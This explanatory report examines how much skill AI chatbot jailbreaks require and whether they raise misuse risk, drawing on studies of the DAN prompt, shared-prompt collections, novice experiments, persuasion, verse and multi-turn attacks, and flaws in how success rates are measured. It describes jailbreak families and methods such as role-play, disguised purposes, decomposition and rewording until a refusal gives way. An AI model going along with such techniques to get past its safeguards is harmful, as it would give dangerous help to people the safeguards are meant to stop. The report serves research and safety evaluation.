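# How Much Skill It Takes to Bypass AI Chatbot Safeguards, and Whether Easy Bypasses Raise the Risk of Misuse

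## What a jailbreak is and what counts as low skill

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Those collections include a good deal about chemistry, computer security and crime, so a capable model could help with dangerous work as readily as with ordinary tasks. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help the safeguards are meant to prevent. People have been writing and sharing jailbreaks since ChatGPT first appeared, and many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences written by people with no technical training. How much jailbreaks raise the risk of misuse depends on how much skill they take and how useful they are to someone who wants to do harm.

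### The layers of safeguards

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests until it tends to decline them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that the biology training examples come partly from real use and partly from invented threat scenarios. This training only makes refusal more likely, so the model may still comply with any given harmful request.

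A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company builds its classifiers from Claude models and can respond to a flag by stopping the answer or giving the main model extra instructions that steer it. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the answer. The two larger GPT-5.6 models have another classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer. On a deliberately hard set of test cases, OpenAI found that the screening caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

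The last safeguards are monitoring and account bans. Anthropic summarizes conversations and searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would reveal. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal. The count covers every breach of its terms, including use from unsupported countries, so it can't be used to estimate the number of jailbreaks. Bans can still raise the skill a jailbreak requires, because a user who needs fifty attempts to find a wording that works may lose the account on the twentieth.

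Developers can switch these layers on and off separately. In 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which is for general use and has added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. Tests also differ in which layers are on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak scores for the bare model, with the production classifiers off, so a jailbreak that worked in those tests might still fail against the product.

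### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the model should refuse and rewords the request until the model complies. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later reads on the user's behalf, and the user is usually the victim. The terms are not quite settled. OpenAI calls planted instructions "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is close to jailbreaking.

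Some jailbreaks work once, for one request, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a subject area. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because many people can use a single discovery for many requests. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of requests, and measures the resources needed to find one.

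### Why plain language can defeat refusal training

The standard explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who traced the failures to two features of how developers train models.

They called the first "competing objectives". A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives usually agree, but a user can frame a request so that refusing would mean breaking off an established pattern or disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, both of which training has heavily penalised. The model's training to be helpful can then outweigh its training to be safe.

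The second is mismatched generalisation. General training covers a vast range of languages, styles and formats, while safety training covers a much smaller set of examples. As a result, the model can interpret some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks from each principle and tried them on the leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, labelling the answers by hand. They used 32 requests drawn from the companies' own safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The control tests are more persuasive evidence for the principles. When the researchers kept the shape of an attack but reversed the instructions that set the two goals at odds, its success on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero. For mismatched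 generalisation, they compared GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that greater ability had created a weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode requests in a certain encoding, so it gave no harmful answers to them, whereas GPT-4 could decode them and sometimes answered.

This two-cause explanation is still a hypothesis. The researchers could not see how either company had trained its model, and they said their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not yet understand well. It is still the working account, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it and looks for further evidence of the second cause.

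More intensive safety training has made models much better at resisting jailbreaks since 2023. Wei and colleagues had argued that making models bigger would not fix either problem, and that training against particular attacks was not enough, since Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack but remained vulnerable to others. More recently, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wei and colleagues also warned that a filter weaker than the model it guards will miss disguised requests that the model can interpret. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity seem to partly solve this problem, because they use the model's own interpretation of the request.

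Most plain-language jailbreaks belong to a few broad families:

- Role-play asks the model to answer as a character who follows different rules.
- A disguised purpose presents the harmful request as part of some legitimate activity.
- Gradual escalation starts from harmless questions and approaches the forbidden one in small steps.
- Unusual language or format puts the request into a form that safety training covered thinly.

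In the 2023 tests, the strongest attacks combined several simple ones. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, notes that role-play can still succeed, particularly when combined with other attacks, even though developers have blocked its best-known versions. It also describes automated attacks, which depend less on the user's ingenuity because AI systems reword a request and score the results until something gets through. GAO concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

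### Four meanings of skill

In this field, a low-skill user is someone with no training in machine learning or security who uses a chatbot through its ordinary interface. This definition of skill combines things that researchers measure separately in experiments.

A jailbreak can take knowledge, time, money and access to tools. Knowledge here means understanding how models and their safeguards work, which is separate from knowing the subject. A chemist with no idea how a language model works can still spot a wrong answer about chemistry. Time is the minutes or weeks of trying before something works. Money pays for subscriptions, computing and other people's expertise. Tools include anything beyond the chat window, such as attack software, the model's own files or an inside view of the safeguards.

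A bypass can require little of one of these and a lot of another. Before the release of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. But the testers were specialists, and OpenAI had let them read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see live how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of that access. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of processor time, so it depended more on money and tools. Neither result is much evidence of what a curious teenager could do in an evening.

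Copying a jailbreak also takes less skill than inventing one. Wei and colleagues tested four prompts from a public sharing site, chosen by the site's votes and scores. One of them got GPT-4 to comply with 86% of 317 harmful requests, and anyone able to paste text could have used it. The same prompt scored zero on Claude v1.3. Someone copying a jailbreak therefore needs almost no knowledge, time or money, but does need a prompt that still works on the model they are using, and developers also search for such prompts so they can block them. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search succeeded on 10% of tasks against the full safeguards, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

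### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every experiment in this area reports an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, not the share of attacks that worked, and that the number of attempts allowed per request varies enormously. They examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request, while its rival scored 31% with one attempt at each.

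If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works one time in a hundred will succeed at least once about 60% of the time over 90 attempts and 98% of the time over 392, even though the attack itself is no better. Even repeating a request word for word can count as an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2, an old and small model from Meta, at a setting that makes its output unusually random, and recorded success on 83% of them. That figure can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots, but it does show that persistence can substitute for knowledge, and that a success rate is a poor measure of skill unless the number of attempts is also reported.

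A person or program must also decide what counts as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used different methods to score the same kind of attack, translation into languages with little training data, on three small models. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock phrase of refusal, but on only 2.7% under a stricter scorer that asked how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers warn that disagreement between scorers does not by itself show which is wrong. In this case, the answers largely support the stricter scorer, because 31 of the 50 they read from one model only translated the request back into English.

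The choice of test requests can make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, models complied with between 31% and 52% before anyone attempted a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless questions in the set, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore reports the rate of unsafe answers to unmodified requests beside the rate under attack. It calculates these rates as a percentage of responses, while many studies use a percentage of requests, so the two kinds of figures are not interchangeable.

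### From a bypass to harm

Even a perfectly measured success rate would show only how often the model answers. For the answer to make the user more capable, it must also be correct, and the user must be able to act on it, which may take materials, equipment or hands-on skill. The help must also be something the user could not have got elsewhere, such as from a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the AI than with the other resources available. Some trials measure it directly by giving the model to one group of novices and withholding it from another.

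A jailbroken answer may not be correct. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not score its accuracy, though the answers often seemed informative to them. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. This loss may be close to zero. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the universal jailbreak that OpenAI found, and 83.6% without it.

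These invented numbers show how far apart the two ends of the chain can be. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot for help with a harmful task, and a jailbreak gets 90 of them an answer. The first column is for a task that needs laboratory work, and the second is for one that a person can finish at a keyboard.

| Invented example | Laboratory task | Keyboard task |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 100 | 100 |
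| Get an answer | 90 | 90 |
| Get a correct answer | 54 | 81 |
| Can carry it out | 9 | 60 |
| Would have managed without the AI | 7 | 15 |
| Succeed only because of the AI | 2 | 45 |

The attack success rate is 90% in both columns, but the uplift is 2 people in the first and 45 in the second. The success rate does limit the uplift, since a model that answers only 5 of the 100 people cannot help more than 5, provided they do not keep trying. Within that limit, the uplift depends on the later rows, which a jailbreak test does not measure. Even a small uplift can be a serious risk if the potential harm is severe. Two more people able to make a dangerous pathogen could be a disaster, whereas two more fraudsters would barely add to the existing number.

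## Prompts shared online and the first test of inexperienced users

### The "Do Anything Now" persona

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Within a month, someone had posted a jailbreak on Reddit, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*. It was a long prompt (the text a user types in) in ordinary English that anyone could paste. It asked the chatbot to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who was free of the usual rules.

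The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced the prompt to a 22-year-old college student, who had started testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend mentioned it. The student borrowed the idea from forum users who were already making the chatbot imitate other characters, and worked out the wording by trial and error. As DAN, ChatGPT offered views on Hitler and speculated about who killed President Kennedy. Most of the answers the Post quoted were embarrassing for OpenAI but of little use to a criminal.

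The post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied the prompt. Within days some of them found that it had stopped working and suspected that OpenAI had blocked it. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, though it had said that it was updating the model every week. A handful of people wrote the prompts and reworded them when they stopped working, then posted the results as numbered versions that everyone else could paste. Version 5.0 went viral in February 2023.

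Enthusiasts soon made it easier to paste in other people's jailbreaks, too. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that a computer science student had set up a website where visitors could try jailbreaks, add their own and vote on how well each one worked. Newcomers could use the votes to skip most of the trial and error. OpenAI told Metz that it might warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies.

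### A year of shared prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of these prompts. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. Their 14 sources were public discussion forums, chat servers that people join by invitation, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets.

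The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, of which 632 had shared only one. The researchers concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing, which is plausible, although an account with a single post could also belong to an expert. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific shared 36 over about eight months. The average jailbreak was 50% longer than an ordinary prompt.

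Shen and colleagues then grouped the prompts by similarity of wording, which gave 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts each, and people shared them for an average of 42 days. The 11 larger groups circulated for an average of 208 days and reached more sites. The group built around DAN lasted from January to October 2023. The difference probably arose because users kept copying and varying the prompts that worked and dropped the rest.

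Members of one invitation-only server asked each other to keep their prompts off public sites to avoid detection, and those prompts took more than three months to become public. People who relied on public sites were therefore sometimes using older prompts. From September 2023, websites supplied about three quarters of new jailbreaks. Some users had begun to publish a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service, so others no longer had to paste in the prompt themselves.

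To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 larger groups and combined them with 390 questions covering 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy then restricted. They tried each combination five times on each of six models, making 107,250 attempts per model, and counted the share that got an answer to the question. A language model scored the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' own about 90% of the time on a sample of 400.

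On GPT-3.5, the model that first ran ChatGPT, the average shared prompt succeeded in 68.5% of attempts. However, it answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak at all, since some of the restricted uses were things like financial advice, which it rarely refused. The separate categories are more informative:

| Questions put to GPT-3.5 | Asked directly | Average shared prompt | Most effective shared prompt |
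|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |

With a pasted jailbreak prompt, the model went from almost never answering questions about fraud to answering more than half the time. For lobbying, the average jailbreak made the model slightly less likely to answer, because some prompts were so clumsy that they triggered refusals of questions it would have answered if asked plainly. A popular prompt picked at random had roughly an even chance of getting an answer about illegal activity, and a user willing to work down a list would very probably have found one that worked nearly every time. Five of the prompts succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4.

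### The first test of inexperienced users

All of those prompts were written by other people. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could write their own. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two thirds were between 18 and 25. The researchers balanced the sample so that half were "novices", who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less on a scale of 1 to 10, and half were "experts", who rated it at 6 or more. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half had to work alone.

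Participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but gave no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Human annotators scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response, and the main measure was each participant's best score.

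Novices often succeeded, but experts did better. Experts had more scores of 2 and 3 and more successes by different routes, while some novices failed at every attempt. According to the paper's abstract, users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". That is fair if it means that beginners could do it, but expertise did make a difference.

The session records show that 39 of the 46 novices started by typing in the forbidden request directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Nearly half of the novices then made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. After that, many of them came up with role-play and disguised purposes on their own, the same broad types of prompt that people were sharing online. Experts tended to imitate prompts they already knew, while the novices' attempts were more varied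 and included a new variation on the disguised purpose that got a detailed answer for every participant who tried it.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to the best scores (p = 0.12). Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary users can succeed without it. But the study had only 46 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Persistence probably mattered more than ChatGPT's help. Participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each, so a typical success came after several refusals.

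The study is good evidence that people who knew little about jailbreaking could get past GPT-3.5's refusal training in plain language, without copying a prompt or using special tools. It can't support much more than that, for several reasons.

The task, getting GPT-3.5 to write fake news, was easy. When Yu and colleagues tested 448 prompts from the internet on three models, jailbreaks succeeded most often in the misinformation category, which includes fake news. The same prompts also worked much less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. A novice who could get a fake story out of GPT-3.5 might have failed to get GPT-4 to answer a question about explosives.

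Participants also needed no expertise to judge the fake news, because a story had to be believable but didn't have to be true. A novice couldn't check an answer about chemistry in the same way.

Participants rated themselves, and few gave themselves 8 or more, so the "experts" were mostly people who felt fairly familiar with jailbreaks. The researchers acknowledge that this weakens any estimate of how much expertise helps. The participants were also young and already used chatbots, and all of them had just heard an explanation of what a jailbreak was, so the share of novices who succeeded can't be taken as the share of the general public who would.

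### Why shared prompts expire

Being able to write new prompts matters because old ones stop working. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz in April 2023 that there would be "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks would stop working as people found new ones. One well-known role-play prompt already worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

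Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but it fell to 10.3% on the November version. The success rate of the most effective prompts also fell on the November version, from 99.8% to 47.7%.

The November model was reacting to the jailbreaks themselves and had not become more cautious in general. It still answered about 41% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, but it refused even a harmless question, such as a simple sum, when they attached some of the failed prompts to it. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected jailbreak prompts regardless of the question.

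A safeguard of that kind works well against exact copies but less well against prompts that look different. When Shen and colleagues automatically reworded the prompts without changing the underlying idea, average success rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and success for the most effective prompts rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's score, though for most prompts that score was very low by then. The ideas still worked after the patch, but less well, since even the best average was far below the 68.5% from March.

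These results are hard to reconcile with the forum users who saw DAN fail within days. One possible reason is that the researchers tested fixed versions that OpenAI kept available to programmers, while the forum users were on the public website, which OpenAI changed constantly. Some of the prompts in the study were also repaired versions of earlier ones. The researchers report that one of the five strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days. This is how long people could find the prompt, and it may have worked for less time, because many prompts stay online long after they stop working.

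A shared prompt can work for months if the developer doesn't block it, and then fail overnight. Popular prompts probably fail sooner, because the ones that are easiest for a beginner to find are also the easiest for the developer to find. Rarer prompts can last longer. In a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller groups, Shen and colleagues found three that still succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the November version, but a user would have had to test a great many prompts to find them.

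### Copying prompts for current models

Developers now routinely check for old jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure the new model resisted them. Widely circulated prompts are obvious candidates for such tests, so a prompt copied from a public list is much less likely to work than it was in early 2023.

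The safeguards around the model have also changed. In 2023, Shen and colleagues tried three filters on GPT-3.5's answers, and the best lowered the average success rate of the shared prompts by only 9 percentage points. Today's classifiers are far more capable, at least in the areas developers consider most dangerous. Anyone who works through a list of old prompts also risks a ban.

OpenAI has moved away from fixed prompts in its own jailbreak tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated attackers that probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate over a conversation. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI was still revising the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive", but they suggest that a newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak.

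Known techniques are still useful to someone who can adapt them, and FAR.AI built the attacks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by recombining existing ones. Adapting them used to take human patience, but Yu and colleagues had already automated some of that work. They gave their participants' 766 failed prompts to a program in which one model rewrote each prompt and another scored the result, and 729 of them eventually got GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) found in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that AI models can do the persuading themselves, which makes jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts.

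## Experiments with ordinary wording and conversation

Most jailbreaks shared in 2023 were long, specially written scripts. Researchers have since tested whether more ordinary language also works, such as follow-up questions, an appeal to authority, a poem or a conversation that gradually changes direction. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that it can, though success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

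### Smaller questions in several languages

*SPEAK EASY* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) tests a method based on two habits seen in records of real conversations with chatbots. People often ask for things in stages, and many don't write in English. The method, also called Speak Easy, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions that look harmless, asks them in several languages and combines the best answers.

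They first tried to identify what makes an answer dangerous in a layperson's hands. They took ten harmful requests with detailed answers and picked four qualities that might matter: being actionable (giving clear steps), informative (giving relevant detail), coherent and concise. GPT-4 rewrote each answer in 16 versions, one for each combination of these qualities. Twenty students then rated how much harm each version could do if someone without specialised knowledge followed it. A regression estimated how much each quality contributed to the ratings, with weights of 0.45 for informativeness, 0.11 for actionability, 0.01 for coherence and zero for conciseness.

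The researchers built a measure called HarmScore from the two qualities that mattered. A refusal scores zero. For any other answer, trained models give a score between 0 and 1 for each quality, and HarmScore is the geometric mean:

HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness)

An answer has to do well on both to score highly. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a HarmScore of 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5.

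HarmScore does not check whether an answer is correct, so a detailed recipe that would fail could still score well. The students, too, were rating how harmful an answer looked. In a later check, 27 graduate students labelled 360 answers as harmful or not. HarmScore matched their labels about as well as asking GPT-4o whether the attack had succeeded (correlations of 0.726 and 0.723).

In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Meta's Llama 3.3, on 1,620 requests from four public collections. They ran each request with and without Speak Easy and used GPT-4o to judge success. On average, Speak Easy raised the attack success rate by 0.319, or about 32 percentage points, and HarmScore by 0.426.

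Those averages include runs in which the researchers added Speak Easy to two technical attacks that a low-skill user would be unlikely to attempt. The results for plain requests are more relevant here and are similar. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 55.5% against GPT-4o, by 30 points against Qwen2 and by 23 points against Llama 3.3.

A program did all the work, using two specially trained models to choose the best answers. A layperson would have to do this by hand, but the choice of answers did not matter very much. When the program picked answers at random, the success rate with GPT-4o on one of the collections fell from 56.0% to 49.5%. Using the method therefore seems to take patience more than good judgement.

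### Persuasion

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere tested whether the tactics people use to persuade each other also work on chatbots. They used seven principles from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. The principles include deference to authority, returning favours and staying consistent with earlier commitments.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) began with two mild requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One asked it to insult the user, which is hardly dangerous, and the other asked how to make a common local anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied 33.3% of the time even with neutral prompts, and 72.0% of the time with persuasive ones.

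In a more demanding follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. They asked the models how to make six regulated substances and paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. An AI judge rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73.

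Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle and statistically significant in 19, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was less than half the size of the effect in the first study. The researchers attribute the difference to the easier requests and weaker model used in that study. Some of the newer models' written reasoning included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

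The effect varied widely by principle. The strongest added 36 points, while four of the seven added 10 or less. Compliance with the control prompts varied even more, from 19% to 57%, although they all asked about the same six substances. The setting in which a request appeared therefore often mattered more than the persuasion.

Repeating a plain request might work about as well as persuasion. If every plain request had a 35.3% chance of success, at least one of two requests would succeed 58% of the time, more often than one persuasive attempt would. The true figure would be lower because compliance varied widely between substances, and a model that always refuses requests about a particular substance would refuse both times.

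### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested a change of style alone in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful request, and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the answers counted as unsafe, but the rate ranged from zero for one model to 100% for another.

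The researchers gave no matching figure for the same 20 requests in plain prose, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed. They did make that comparison in a larger experiment, using an AI model to turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the original requests to 43.07% for the verse versions.

| Developer | Plain prose | Verse |
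|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

Developers have since replaced most of these 2025 models, but the differences between developers are still striking because DeepSeek's and Google's models looked fairly safe in the plain-prose test. A safety test that uses only plain requests can miss a weakness of this size.

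The results fit Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, because a model may understand verse without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the largest model gave unsafe answers to 6.14% of the verse requests, the middle one to 3.73% and the smallest to 1.47%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to understand the request in the poem. They did not test which feature of verse causes the effect, so metaphor might matter much more than rhythm or rhyme.

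Their definition of success was broad. Three AI judges voted on each answer, marking it unsafe if it contained harmful instructions or merely engaged with the request in a compliant way. A vague poem in reply could count as a success. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test. Human annotators checked 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judges, but they applied the same rules. The researchers describe their rates as a likely lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that doesn't require any useful content.

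### Cisco's conversations

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, had got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which credits the Wall Street Journal with the story, the researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that success rates ranged from 8% to 88%.

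The 88% figure comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a broader report that Cisco had published in May, and is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons. The news accounts of the five-turn demonstration give no number of attempts and no comparison with direct questions. The demonstration shows that such a bypass is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often one would work.

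Conley and Chang tested 15 models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over longer conversations. The attacks covered many subjects, from murder to getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
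| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |

The 88% rate came from one model with its reasoning switched off, and switching reasoning on halved the rate. Twelve of the 15 models were below 31%. Conversation did not always help the attacker. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than against single prompts. The two tests used different collections of attacks, so the gap between the columns does not isolate the effect of conversation.

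Cisco's own team had already labeled each attempt as a success or a failure, based on whether the attacker had achieved the aim of that attempt. Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels, and they tell readers not to treat the result "as an absolute ground-truth harm rate". They also chose prompts partly for their high success rates and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a member of the public would experience.

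Cisco also sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its AI Defense product includes automated red-teaming (Chang and Varakantam, 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*), and in the May report Cisco suggests that companies commission independent tests of this kind if a developer doesn't publish its own. Cisco is open about the report's limits, but the news coverage left most of them out.

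### How automated judges inflate success rates

All four experiments produced more answers than people could realistically read, and three relied on AI judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how reliably such judges assess jailbroken answers. Human labellers rated 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. The researchers then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four widely used AI judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

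That result understates how well AI judges would do on a full set of answers, because the labellers saw only answers that another AI judge had already marked as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the answers in the sample are the ones that determine an attack success rate, and many of them were harmless.

False alarms inflate reported success rates most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and an attacker collects 100 harmless answers to one request, the chance that the judge flags at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The study would then count that request as a success. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the attack with the highest reported success rate, which relied on mass repetition, had the lowest rate after correction. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's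 precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. With a precision of 60%, a reported rate of 80% becomes 48%.

This problem affects the four experiments to different degrees. Bisconti and colleagues made one attempt per request, so false alarms could not accumulate over repeated attempts. Meincke and colleagues used the same judge for the persuasive and neutral prompts, so a judge that was equally lenient with both would raise both rates and might leave the difference roughly unchanged. Speak Easy is more vulnerable because it selects the answers that look most actionable and informative, and those same features may raise a judge's score.

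Judges can also miss harmful answers. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two judges with human reviewers. One judge marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The other did so far less often but agreed less with the reviewers overall. The choice of judge affects the result, as it did with the scorers that Nguyen and colleagues compared. This is another reason not to rank these four methods by their headline figures.

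### How mild requests exaggerate the effect

Subtracting the rate at which a model answers plain requests accounts for the answers it would have given without a jailbreak. But jailbreaks also work more easily on mild requests, which the subtraction does not correct for.

Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose substances that the models only sometimes helped with. This was a sensible way to detect an effect, since persuasion can't raise a compliance rate of 100% and may not visibly move a rate of zero, but it means the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests. Persuasion roughly doubled the odds of compliance (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal). If it also doubled the odds for a request that a model answers 1% of the time, compliance would rise only to about 2%. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over in this way, but there is no reason to expect a 16-point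 rise on requests that models almost always refuse.

The mildness of the requests explains much less of the other results. GPT-4o refused most of the Speak Easy requests when asked directly. In the verse study, the share of unsafe answers to requests about weapons of mass destruction rose from 6.81% to 45.13%, about as much as in the milder categories. Those answers were not refusals, but it is unclear whether they contained anything useful.

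### Whether an untrained person would succeed

Lennart Meincke told Penn Today that "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques" (*How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*). The experiment supports a narrower claim, because researchers wrote the persuasive prompts with help from one of the best-known experts on persuasion, and a program sent them. Specialists were also behind the other three experiments, and none of the four tested whether an untrained person could get past a refusal.

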